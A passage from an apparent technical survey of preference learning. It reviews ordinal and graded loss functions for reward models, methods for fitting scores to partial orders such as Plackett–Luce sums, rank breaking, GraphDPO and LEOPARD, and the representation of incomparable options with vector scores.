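| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

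The margin loss comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models. It assumes that a stronger grade calls for a larger lead, by an amount the developer knows in advance. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which has the same effect as copying each "much better" pair three times. It assumes that a strong preference deserves more weight, but it sets no target lead. The soft-label loss in effect converts ordinal grades into cardinal ones, by treating each grade as a probability p that the winner is really better. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, so a label of 0.75 has a target lead of 1.10 and a label of 0.95 has a target of 2.94.

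*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that none of these losses comes from a model of how people choose grades. The objection is slightly overstated for the margin loss, because in the ordered-logit model σ(d − m) is the probability that a judge gives *at least* the grade whose lower threshold is m. The margin loss just leaves out the upper threshold, so a "slightly better" grade never limits how large the gap can be.

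These choices can matter a great deal. Suppose three judges find A slightly better than B, and a fourth finds B much better than A. The table shows the gap each loss would fit, using the numbers above and, for the last two rows, thresholds of ±0.5 and ±2.

| Loss | Fitted gap in A's favour |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring grades | 1.10 |
| Margin (1 and 3) | 1.71 |
| Scaled (1 and 3) | 0 |
| Soft label (0.75 and 0.95) | 0.30 |
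| Ordered logit | 0.52 |
| All-threshold | 0.37 |

Under the scaled loss, the one strong preference exactly cancels the three mild ones. The margin loss instead gives A a bigger lead than if the grades had been ignored.

### Results with human grades

The evidence for the hand-set losses is modest. *Llama 2* reports that in Meta's tests, the margin improved accuracy on clearly separated pairs but also pushed the scores towards two extremes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a margin alone brought only minor gains on strongly separated pairs, and that combining it with soft labels worked better. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

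Wang and colleagues compared three of the losses on the same data, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses, the models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the three scores rose to 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, so the choice of starting model mattered about as much as the choice of loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later paper on a larger dataset, cites this result as its reason for using the scaled loss.

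In the main test of learned thresholds, Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on each of the two HelpSteer datasets. They used three versions of ordinal regression: the ordered-logit loss with symmetric thresholds (ζ and −ζ), the same loss with every threshold free, and the all-threshold loss.

Learning the thresholds lets the scores grow without limit, as unanimous judgments do under Bradley–Terry. If the score gap is 1.25, in the middle of the "slightly better" interval from 0.5 to 2, that grade has a probability of 0.36. Doubling every score and threshold raises the probability to 0.64, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.999. So if a model is flexible enough to place every training pair in the right interval, the loss keeps falling as the scores and thresholds grow. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the sum of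 the squared thresholds. This limits the scores too, because larger scores alone would push the gaps out of their intervals. Without the penalty, the thresholds grew throughout training. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.1), they moved in sudden jumps, and the researchers excluded checkpoints saved during the jumps. The method removes the hand-set margins but still needs some tuning by hand.

The table summarizes twelve average scores for each method, one for every combination of three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench).

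| Method | Mean on RewardBench | Mean on RM-Bench | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 of 12 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 of 12 |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 of 12 |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 of 12 |
| Ordered logit, free thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 of 12 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 of 12 |

The symmetric version did best overall, but not in every comparison. On RewardBench it beat the best hand-set loss by 4.1 points with Llama trained on HelpSteer2, but lost to it by 3.9 points with Zephyr trained on the same data. Each result comes from a single random seed. The other two ordinal methods did worse on average than the margin and scaled losses, so learning thresholds isn't enough by itself. The all-threshold result may understate how well that loss works, because the paper's printed formula puts "about equal"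 and "slightly better" in the same interval, which would have hurt performance if the code does the same.

The main comparison also leaves out the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which appears only in an analysis of errors. In that analysis, with Llama and HelpSteer2, it made 433 errors on RewardBench against 282 for the symmetric version. (The lower figure is hard to reconcile with that model's average score of 84.3%, since RewardBench has 2,985 tasks.) The average wrong-way gap was 3.83 for Bradley–Terry and 0.50 for ordered logit, which the paper interprets as much less severe errors. But raw gaps from the two models aren't comparable, because the threshold penalty shrinks all of the ordinal model's scores and the analysis doesn't correct for this.

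A model with thresholds can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact level, out of seven, 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The paper's higher figures of about 55% and 85% come from validation data in a different run, on HelpSteer3. Always answering "equal" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time, judging by Wang and colleagues' figures for the whole HelpSteer2 dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to already trained margin, scaled and soft-label models, which reached at most 16.1% for the exact level and 48.7% within one level, below both the symmetric model and the constant guess.

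A test with corrupted labels raises doubts about how much the exact grade matters. The researchers randomly moved labels up or down one level, which never reverses a preference. Even when they did this to every label, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing half the labels with completely random ones lowered accuracy to 75.7%. The one-level shifts were equally likely to go up or down, so they weren't the systematic bias that the paper says the thresholds absorbed. A simpler explanation for their small effect is that benchmark accuracy depends mainly on the direction of the preferences and perhaps a rough idea of their strength.

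Afsharrad and colleagues also give versions of these losses for DPO but haven't tested them.

### Grades as shares of the population

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave soft labels a clearer meaning. They define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer the response, and suggest telling annotators this. They assume only that the labels are right on average, meaning that for any pair, the expected label equals the true share of people who prefer the first response.

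Under this assumption, graded labels have the same expected loss as binary labels, but less noise. Suppose 73.1% of people prefer A to B. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.731 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.197. If judges can also answer ½, and always choose one of the two labels nearest the true share, the variance is 0.062. Adding ¼ and ¾ as options reduces it to 0.004. Liu, Pan and colleagues proved more generally that Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones. The usual bound on the gap between training and test error is therefore at least as tight.

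The main question is whether grades measure agreement between people. If one answer is a copy of another with an added typo, almost everyone would prefer the original, so the correct label is close to 1. But an annotator describing the size of the difference would choose "slightly better", which corresponds to 0.75. An annotator who follows the guideline has to predict other people's choices rather than give their own opinion.

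The experiments didn't test this assumption, because they used an existing reward model to generate labels that satisfied it exactly. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1B parameters | Gemma, 2B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

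Most of the gain came from adding a third level. On held-out data of the same kind as the training data, all four versions were within about half a point of each other.

A second experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no consistent pattern as this share rose from 0 to 75%. The predicted probabilities improved much more clearly. With 25% ties, the cross-entropy (the average log loss against the labelling model's probabilities) fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Training only on ties failed, giving a cross-entropy of 0.693 (ln 2), the same as predicting 50% for every pair.

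Liu, Pan and colleagues reject the Rao–Kupper model for reward modelling because its threshold needs tuning and a five-level version would need several thresholds. Learning the thresholds mostly removes this problem, but their soft-label loss is still simpler to use.

### A distribution over quality levels

The methods so far give each response a single score and apply the grades to the gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a distribution over nine quality levels for each response. A language model reads the response, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token become the distribution. The chance that the chosen response c beats the rejected response r is then

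$$P(c \succ r) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} P(s_c = i)\,P(s_r < i),$$

and training minimizes its negative log. With only three levels (bad, normal and good), suppose A's probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and B's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A then beats B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.48. B beats A with probability 0.17, and the two share a level with probability 0.35.

This Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model can represent uncertainty about a response, for example by splitting the probability between 2 and 8 when annotators disagree. It still needs only ordinary comparisons for training. Because equal levels count against the prediction, training tends to push winners towards 9 and losers towards 1. The final reward is the average level. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, so the reward is no longer purely ordinal.

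With the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the new loss with Bradley–Terry lowered benchmark results by 1.1 to 2.1 points. An optional second method labels each response good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put most of its probability on the numbers 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. A test on role-playing conversations with a smaller Qwen model gave these average results over four measures:

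| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5% | 66.3% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 64.2% | 67.9% |
| Ordinal probabilistic model | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| The same, with quality labels | 65.4% | 70.2% |

The distribution was hardly better than a simple margin. Quality labels helped more, but they add information that comparisons don't contain, because two responses can both be bad even if one is much better. On general benchmarks, the labels improved results on tasks with checkable answers and lowered them on RewardBench. According to the paper, the cause may be errors in the labels, which an AI model assigned with only light human correction.

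### Strength from response times and agreement

When annotators have not graded the strength of a preference, other data may indicate it. People tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better, but some people are faster than others and long texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups, such as the answers from one annotator, and uses only the order of the times.

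Suppose an annotator takes 1.2 seconds to choose A over C and 2.3 seconds to choose A over B. ResponseRank ranks the two *comparisons*, with the faster one first, and adds a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. Each comparison's score is the winner's score minus the loser's, here 2 for A over C and 1 for A over B. The Plackett–Luce probability of this ranking is 0.486, the same as for the ranking of the answers themselves.

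Training on this ranking favours a bigger lead for A over C than for A over B. Placing both comparisons above the dummy item also favours positive leads. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so data without response times can go into the same training run.

In simulations where response times did reflect strength, the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained reward models on real annotations from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and tested them on RewardBench 2 with 30 random seeds. Response times didn't help, possibly because annotators were also filling in grades and written reasons. Using the stated grades (slight or clear) gained 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed gained 3.0 points and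 matched Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. This saving is less useful if each pair needs four annotations.

Even random strength rankings beat the standard three-epoch Bradley–Terry baseline on MultiPref's test set, so part of the benefit there came from the ranking loss reducing overfitting. The random rankings did not beat the baseline on RewardBench 2.

### When "much better" means different things

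Stated grades may help so little because annotators don't use them consistently. Wang and colleagues measured agreement in the raw HelpSteer2 data with a version of Cohen's κ that penalizes large disagreements more. They found a κ of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering raised it to 0.878, but the filter necessarily increased agreement by keeping only the three most similar grades for each pair. It also removed pairs with an average grade near zero. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, so such an average usually meant that they had disagreed about which response was better. Afsharrad and colleagues kept these pairs as their "equal" level, which therefore mixes pairs of similar responses with pairs that annotators disagreed about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs, also found frequent disagreement about open-ended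 questions.

Two people can give different grades even when they perceive the same difference. At a gap of 1, a judge whose top threshold is 2 says "much better" 27% of the time, while a judge whose top threshold is 4 says it 5% of the time. Cattelan notes that some people use only part of a scale, and describes models in which the thresholds vary between people. Fitting these models takes many answers from each person. A judge who often says "much better" may also have stronger preferences rather than a lower threshold, and with one answer per pair there is usually no way to tell which. ResponseRank avoids comparing grades between people, but as a result it can't be used to determine whose preferences are stronger.

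The same person may also change standards between questions. If a judge grades each pair of answers against what seems possible for that question, "much better" might describe the difference between advice that saves a carpet and advice that ruins it, or between two suggested names for a cat. A model with shared thresholds assigns both pairs a similar gap. Separate thresholds for each question would avoid this, but most questions in these datasets have only one or two comparisons, which is too few to estimate them.

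Difficult questions also distort grades by making judgments noisier. If the judge's noise doubles while the true gap stays at 1, strong grades become more common in both directions: the chance of "A is much better" rises from 27% to 38%, and the chance of "B is much better" from 5% to 18%. Clearer definitions, such as the 75% guideline or the amount a judge would pay for the better answer, can make grades more comparable, but they don't remove this noise.

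## Fitting one score to a partial order

A judge may have a complete ranking in mind but report only part of it, for example by naming the best answer without ranking the rest. The learner then has to fit scores to a partial order. Most methods below assume that a complete ranking exists. Truly incomparable answers have no hidden order to recover, so they need a different kind of model.

### Adding up the rankings that fit

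A linear extension of a partial order is a total order that agrees with all of its relations. "A beats B and A beats C" has two linear extensions, A, B, C and A, C, B. The judge's hidden ranking must be one of them, so the probability of the report is the sum of their probabilities. For any partial order O,

$$P(O) = \sum_{R \,\in\, \mathrm{Ext}(O)} P(R),$$

where Ext(O) is the set of linear extensions. With the carpet answers' scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett–Luce model gives 0.486 + 0.179 = 0.665.

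Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644, which is too low for the probability that A beats both B and C because the two wins aren't independent. In the Plackett–Luce model, A's random error is the same in both comparisons. If A beat B, its error was probably favourable, which raises its chance of also beating C from 0.881 to 0.910.

Multiplying the probabilities of the comparisons gives the exact result when the comparisons have no option in common. Suppose a fourth answer, D, has a score of −1, and the judge reports A ≻ B and C ≻ D. Six of the 24 possible rankings are consistent with this report. Their probabilities add up to 0.534, which is 0.731 × 0.731, because the errors of A and B are independent of those of C and D.

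These calculations assume that all of a judge's answers come from one ranking. If the judge instead forms a fresh impression for each question, the errors aren't shared. The correct figure is then 0.644, and the judge's answers will sometimes form a cycle.

The sum quickly becomes infeasible. Ten options with no known relations have 3,628,800 linear extensions. A computer can find one linear extension quickly, but Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting them is #P-complete, which means counting them is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The Plackett–Luce sum is at least as hard, because when n options have equal scores, the probability of a partial order is its number of linear extensions divided by n!.

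### Orders with short formulas

A large number of linear extensions isn't always a problem. Five separate pairs among ten options have 113,400 of them, but the probability is a product of just five factors. More generally, let D(i) be the set of options that the report places below option i, and consider the product

$$\prod_i \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \in D(i)} e^{s_j}}.$$

Each factor is the chance that option i is the best of the group made up of i and every option below it. The product is the exact Plackett–Luce probability whenever the options above any given option form a total order. Full rankings, subset rankings, top-k lists, best-of-several choices and separate pairs all meet this condition.

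One dataset can therefore mix these forms. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) gives the example of four friends choosing among restaurants 1 to 4. Suppose the restaurants' worths (the values of e^s) are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

| Report | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ranks all four: 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.06 |
| Top two are 4, then 3 | 0.2 |
| Ranks 3, 4, 1 and doesn't know 2 | 0.3 |
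| Would choose 3 out of 1, 2 and 3 | 0.5 |

The likelihood of all four reports is the product of these probabilities, 0.0018.

"Both A and B beat C" is the simplest order for which the formula fails, because two unordered options are above C. The exact probability is 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702, but the formula gives 0.644.

This report is an example of ordered groups, in which the judge ranks one group above another but leaves the order within each group open. According to Turner and colleagues, the ROlogit package treats tied ranks this way and sums over every strict ranking that could lie behind them. A top group of m options has m! internal orders, but the sum reduces to a single integral. If T is the top group and W is the total worth of everything below it, then

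$$P(T \text{ above the rest}) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i \in T} \bigl(1 - v^{\,e^{s_i}/W}\bigr)\, dv.$$

For A and B above C, this gives 0.702. With more than two groups, the probability is a product of such integrals, one for each group except the last. Evaluating them numerically avoids a sum over linear extensions for ordered groups, but this method doesn't extend to general partial orders.

### Splitting the order into pairs

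A common alternative is rank breaking, which splits each order into pairwise comparisons and uses at most one term per pair. It converges to the right scores when it uses every pair from complete rankings. It may not converge to them with partial orders, because the hidden ranking can influence which pairs appear in the data.

The table assumes an unlimited number of judges, each with a Plackett–Luce ranking based on true scores of 2, 1 and 0.

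| What each judge reports | Scores fitted to the pairs |
|---|---|
| The best answer | 2, 1, 0 |
| The worst answer | 2.58, 1.05, 0 |
| A against B and B against C, plus A against C if transitivity implies it | 2.25, 1.13, 0 |
| A against B, then the winner against C | 2.63, 1.72, 0 |

Summing over linear extensions would recover 2, 1, 0 in every row.

In the last row, B meets C only after beating A, which usually means that B's error was favourable, so B looks much stronger than it is. The row above shows that adding relations implied by transitivity can do harm. A judge's answers imply an order for A and C only if B falls between them. The ranking A, B, C is 20 times as likely as C, B, A, but the true odds of A beating C are only 7.4 to 1.

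*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes how to split a partial order into pairs safely. The method uses only separators, which are options that the judge has ranked against every other option on offer and placed above at least one. In the paper's example, a is above b and d, b is above c, both c and d are above e, and e is above f. This order contains 13 pairs, and its separators are a and e. The method therefore keeps a's five wins and e's win over f, and discards the other seven pairs.

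All the pairs from one separator must have the same weight. Khetan and Oh recommend 1/(κ − p), where κ is the number of options on offer and p is the separator's position. Each of a's five pairs therefore gets a weight of 1/5, and e's only pair gets a weight of 1. In a simulation with 1,024 options, the squared error of this method kept falling in proportion to the number of judges. The same number of randomly chosen pairs, weighted equally, generally gave the wrong scores, but could be more accurate in small samples because the estimates varied less.

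Using only separators loses information. A report of the worst answer contains no separator, so the method discards it. Khetan and Oh also analysed judges who identify only the option in position p and the unordered groups above and below it. Summing over the hidden orders takes about (p − 1)! operations per judge, while the separator method takes κ − p. Their bounds allow its squared error to be roughly p times as large as the best possible, ignoring logarithmic factors. The integral for ordered groups avoids the (p − 1)! operations without discarding any information.

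### Sampling complete rankings

For general partial orders, a learner can sample linear extensions instead of listing them all. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences*, do this with expectation–maximization, which alternates between two steps:

1. For each report, sample several complete rankings that agree with it, using the current scores.
2. Fit new scores to the sampled rankings as if they were real data.

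If the report is "A is best" and the current scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the sample should contain the ranking A, B, C about 73% of the time and A, C, B about 27%. Sampling the two rankings equally often would create false evidence that B and C are equally good.

The same idea works for a neural network. The gradient of the exact loss is the average ListMLE gradient over the report's linear extensions, weighted by their probabilities under the current model. A developer can therefore estimate it by sampling a few of these rankings and averaging their gradients.

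The difficult part is drawing the sample correctly. One option is to insert the items into a ranking one at a time, allowing only positions that agree with the report. This is fast but can get the probabilities badly wrong. In one example, options 1, 2 and 3 have worths 1, 2 and 3, and the judge reports only that option 1 beats option 3. The ranking 2, 1, 3 should then appear one third of the time, but insertion produces it two thirds of the time. This happens because insertion orders options 1 and 2 before it takes account of option 1's win over option 3, and that win is evidence that option 1 ranked high. Liu, Zhao and colleagues correct the error by randomly rejecting some of the proposed rankings.

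Their other method, Gibbs sampling, gives every option a noisy utility and redraws the utilities one at a time, keeping each between those of the options known to be above and below it. Each pass over the options takes little computation, but nobody has proved how many passes are enough. The corrected insertion method has a proven bound for ordered groups, but the bound grows exponentially with the square of the number of options.

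In simulations with ten options, Liu, Zhao and colleagues kept each comparison with probability one half and added those implied by transitivity, which left under 75% of all pairs. With two sampled rankings per report and five rounds of fitting, they estimated the scores almost as accurately as a method given the complete rankings. Gibbs sampling was slightly faster and more accurate than corrected insertion.

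Zhao and Xia caution that expectation–maximization is often slow and that it's unclear whether it converges to the true parameters. This is a bigger concern for mixtures of several Plackett–Luce models than for a single table of scores, where the exact log-likelihood is concave and so has no local maxima below the global one where the procedure could get stuck. Too few samples or rounds can still leave an error.

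### Why pairs are missing

Even the exact sum can give the wrong scores unless a judge would be equally likely to give the same partial report under each of the report's linear extensions. Every row of the table above meets this condition. For example, a judge who reports only that C is worst would do so whether the hidden ranking was A, B, C or B, A, C.

Judges who skip close comparisons violate the condition. If they compare A and B but answer only when the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, the effect is the same as dropping ties under the Rao–Kupper model. Dropping ties turned a true gap of 1 into 1.47 when ν was 3. With only two options, each report is either complete or empty, so neither sampling nor a sum over linear extensions can correct this.

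The theory and tests of these methods mostly exclude cases where a judge's ranking affects what the judge leaves out. Liu, Zhao and colleagues removed pairs independently at random. Zhao and Xia assume that the form of each report is independent of the judge's ranking. Khetan and Oh fix the shape of the partial order before the judge fills in the options, and leave shapes that depend on the ranking to future work. Good results under these conditions are therefore weak evidence that the methods work on data in which people chose what to skip.

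Choosing the pairs before seeing any answers is safer. Pairs chosen this way don't bias the scores, even if they are all close, as long as judges answer every question. If judges may skip questions, the researcher can require answers to a random sample of the skipped ones and check whether the fitted model predicts them.

### LEOPARD

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses partial orders to combine different kinds of feedback for training an agent, such as a simulated robot. Its method, LEOPARD, turns each preference into a partial order with one pair. It places good demonstrations above everything the agent has done and bad demonstrations below it. Rankings of the demonstrations add further relations.

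The likelihood is the product formula given earlier, with each score multiplied by a coefficient for the reliability of the feedback. If a teacher ranks all the good demonstrations and provides no bad ones, the formula gives the exact Plackett–Luce probability of the demonstration order. If the teacher also provides bad demonstrations, the formula is only approximate, because many unordered agent attempts then rank above each bad one.

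The formula still favors the right order. If the total negative log-likelihood is below log 2 (about 0.693), each factor in the product is above one half, so every option has a higher score than everything ranked below it. The loss can't fall that low if the feedback contains contradictions.

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 random seeds for each setting. Given preferences and good demonstrations, it beat two alternatives on all four tasks. One was an imitation method that also uses preferences, and the other learned a reward from demonstrations and then refined it with preferences. However, LEOPARD also received rankings of the demonstrations, which the alternatives couldn't use, and the researchers set the amount of feedback to what LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the partial-order likelihood.

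The best mix of feedback varied between tasks. Good demonstrations alone worked best on Lunar Lander and Ant, adding preferences worked best on Half Cheetah, and using every type worked best on Cliff Walking. All the feedback was synthetic, with preferences sampled from the true rewards and demonstrations taken from trained agents.

Placing every demonstration above or below all the agent's attempts can also create false relations. In Cliff Walking, an untrained agent could easily do as badly as the bad demonstrations, so the researchers stopped ranking its attempts above them. If an agent became better than its teacher, it would also be wrong to rank the good demonstrations above all its attempts.

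### GraphDPO

GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, introduced in May 2026, applies the same product formula to direct preference optimization. For each prompt, let V be the set of responses with at least one response below them, and let h_i be the log-ratio h_θ(x, y_i). The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{graph}} = -\frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{i \in V} \log \frac{e^{\beta h_i}}{e^{\beta h_i} + \sum_{j \in D(i)} e^{\beta h_j}}.$$

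With two responses, this is the DPO loss. It never compares unordered responses directly, so a tie doesn't pull their scores together, although it would in the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model. The paper describes the loss as a surrogate rather than a true likelihood for general partial orders. It isn't exact for ordered groups either, since for "both A and B beat C" it is the same as splitting the order into two pairs. Reports of the worst answer would therefore give the same biased scores of 2.58, 1.05 and 0.

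The loss is defined for any partial order, but Liu, Sun and colleagues tested it only on ordered groups of tied responses, which form a weak order. For the mathematics problems in GSM8K and MATH-500, the groups are correct and incorrect answers. For APPS, a programming benchmark, each group contains programs that pass the same share of hidden tests. Two programs that pass the same number of tests are therefore treated as tied, even if they pass different ones. A program that passes tests 1 to 3 ranks above one that passes only test 4, even though neither passes every test the other does.

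Ordered groups can't represent every partial order. Suppose A beats B and nothing is known about how C compares with either. Putting C in A's group implies that C beats B, and putting it in B's group implies that A beats C. Giving C its own group adds two relations, one with A and one with B.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters and eight responses per prompt. The table shows test accuracy.

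| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| SWEPO | 91.3% | 85.0% | 67.4% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.8% | 88.9% | 73.8% |

PRO applies a Plackett–Luce loss to a strict ranking, so it has to put tied responses in an arbitrary order. SWEPO contrasts weighted groups of good and bad responses. GraphDPO beats every alternative by more than the variation between seeds, but much of its lead over PRO may come from not ranking tied responses against each other. With only two responses per prompt, GraphDPO and PRO should have the same loss when one response is correct and the other is wrong, and differ only when both are correct or both are wrong. In a single-seed test on GSM8K, GraphDPO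 led PRO by 2.1 points with two responses per prompt and by 3.7 points with eight.

The experiments also don't include DPO on every pair of responses from different groups, which would be the most direct test of the new loss. The DPO baseline used only one pair from each set of eight responses.

Liu, Sun and colleagues argue that deeper orders help, because GraphDPO improved on the untrained model on APPS by 16.8 points for prompts listed as having two groups, 25.9 for three, and 36.2 for four or more. These categories contain 329, 58 and 13 prompts, which add up to all 400 in the analysis, but the paper also reports that only 47% of prompts had two or more groups. About 210 of the 329 "two-group" prompts must therefore have had only one, meaning that all eight programs from the untrained model passed the same share of tests. In some cases they may have passed every test, which would leave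 no room for improvement. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that the depth of the order caused the gains.

### Inferring the partial order itself

The methods so far estimate scores from partial orders. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (Jiang and Nicholls, 2024) instead estimates a partial order from complete or partial lists, and treats that order as real rather than as an incomplete view of a total order. The data are witness lists from twelfth-century legal documents, and the aim is to recover the social hierarchy among the bishops listed. If the hierarchy leaves two bishops unordered, either may appear first in a list.

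In the simplest model, each list is drawn uniformly at random from the linear extensions of the hidden order. Suppose two lists read A, B, C and B, A, C. An order that places both A and B above C has two linear extensions, so it gives the two lists a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. An order with no relations allows all six rankings, so it gives the two lists a probability of 1/36. The likelihood is therefore highest for the order made up of all the relations that the lists share.

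One copying error can change this result. If a third list reads C, A, B, no relation holds in all three lists, and the best-fitting order has no relations. Jiang and Nicholls therefore allow for errors in the lists by using a Mallows model whose central ranking is a linear extension of the hidden order. The order with A and B above C then remains possible, because the third list could be a corrupted copy of A, B, C.

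The model combines this likelihood with a prior distribution over partial orders. The prior is designed to give roughly equal weight to shallow and deep hierarchies, and it allows ties by grouping bishops who have the same relations to everyone else. The resulting probability distribution over hierarchies shows which relations are well supported and which are uncertain. The model fitted the bishops' lists better than well-known models that allow only total orders.

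Counting linear extensions is again the main computational obstacle, because the likelihood depends on the count and the algorithm must evaluate many candidate orders. The method also produces relations among the named individuals rather than a score function, so it can't rank a bishop who isn't in any of the lists.

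## Learning when two options are incomparable

A judge who values both thoroughness and brevity may have no preference order for two answers, but a method that assumes a hidden ranking will rank them anyway. A model can avoid this by giving each answer several scores. It can also keep a single ranking and leave some pairs unordered, but this represents the model's uncertainty about the order rather than the answers being incomparable.

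### Why one score isn't enough

If each answer gets a single score, two incomparable answers, A and B, must be either ranked or tied. A tie fails the small-improvement test because any slightly better version of A, called A+, would then score higher than B, even though the judge still can't choose between A+ and B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument behind this test to the 1950s. In Joseph Raz's version, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career doesn't seem to beat the musical one, so the two can't be equally good.

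Philosophers disagree about what the argument establishes. One objection is that the careers do have an order and we just don't know it. John Broome and others think that "better" is vague, so it may be indeterminate which career is better. Ruth Chang holds that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. If the problem is ignorance, the right model for a learner is a single ranking with some uncertainty. But if the values really conflict, more data won't reveal an order between the careers, because there isn't one.

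With a threshold, a single score seems able to represent incomparable options. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking*, rank one option above another only if its score is higher by more than λ, which always produces a partial order. If λ = 1 and the scores are 0 for A, 0.75 for B and 1.5 for A+, the improved answer A+ ranks above the original A, and B is unordered relative to both.

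The rescue fails once B can be improved too. Suppose A+ beats A, B+ beats B, and every other pair is incomparable. Then s(A+) − s(A) and s(B+) − s(B) are both greater than λ, so their sum is greater than 2λ. But

$$[s(A^+) - s(A)] + [s(B^+) - s(B)] = [s(A^+) - s(B)] + [s(B^+) - s(A)],$$

so at least one bracket on the right is also greater than λ. The model must therefore rank A+ above B or B+ above A, whatever the scores are.

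### Scores with several criteria

A vector score gives each answer one number per criterion. Option X beats option Y, or dominates it, if X is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one:

$$X \succ Y \iff u_i(X) \ge u_i(Y) \text{ for all } i, \text{ and } u_j(X) > u_j(Y) \text{ for some } j.$$

If the two vectors are identical, the options are tied. If each option is better than the other on at least one criterion, they are incomparable. Here are possible scores for the carpet answers, assuming the bleach advice is also a page long.

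| Answer | Thoroughness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A+ | 3.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| B+ | 1 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A+ beats A, B+ beats B, and all four beat C. No version of A is comparable with any version of B, a pattern that a single score can't produce.

Dominance doesn't depend on how large a difference is. If someone cut answer C to the words "Use bleach", its brevity might rise to 4. Neither A nor B would then dominate it, even though following it would still ruin the carpet. Adding criteria makes this problem worse by making dominance rarer. If the criteria are independent and have no ties, the chance that one of two random options dominates the other is 50% with two criteria, 25% with three, and only 0.2% with ten.

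A weighted sum of the scores on each criterion gives a complete ranking again, but the weights then decide the order of options that were incomparable. A beats B if thoroughness has more than half the weight, and loses if it has less. Both beat the page-long C under any positive weights. In general, X dominates Y when X does at least as well under every choice of non-negative weights and strictly better under some. Vector scores can therefore also represent a judge whose weights are vague.

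### How many criteria an order needs

Each criterion ranks all the options in a total order, and the partial order keeps only the relations that hold in every ranking. The order dimension is the smallest number of total orders that produce the partial order this way. If A and B both beat C and are incomparable with each other, the dimension is 2, because the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C both place C last but order A and B differently. A thousand mutually incomparable options also need only two criteria, because no relation holds in both a ranking and its reverse.

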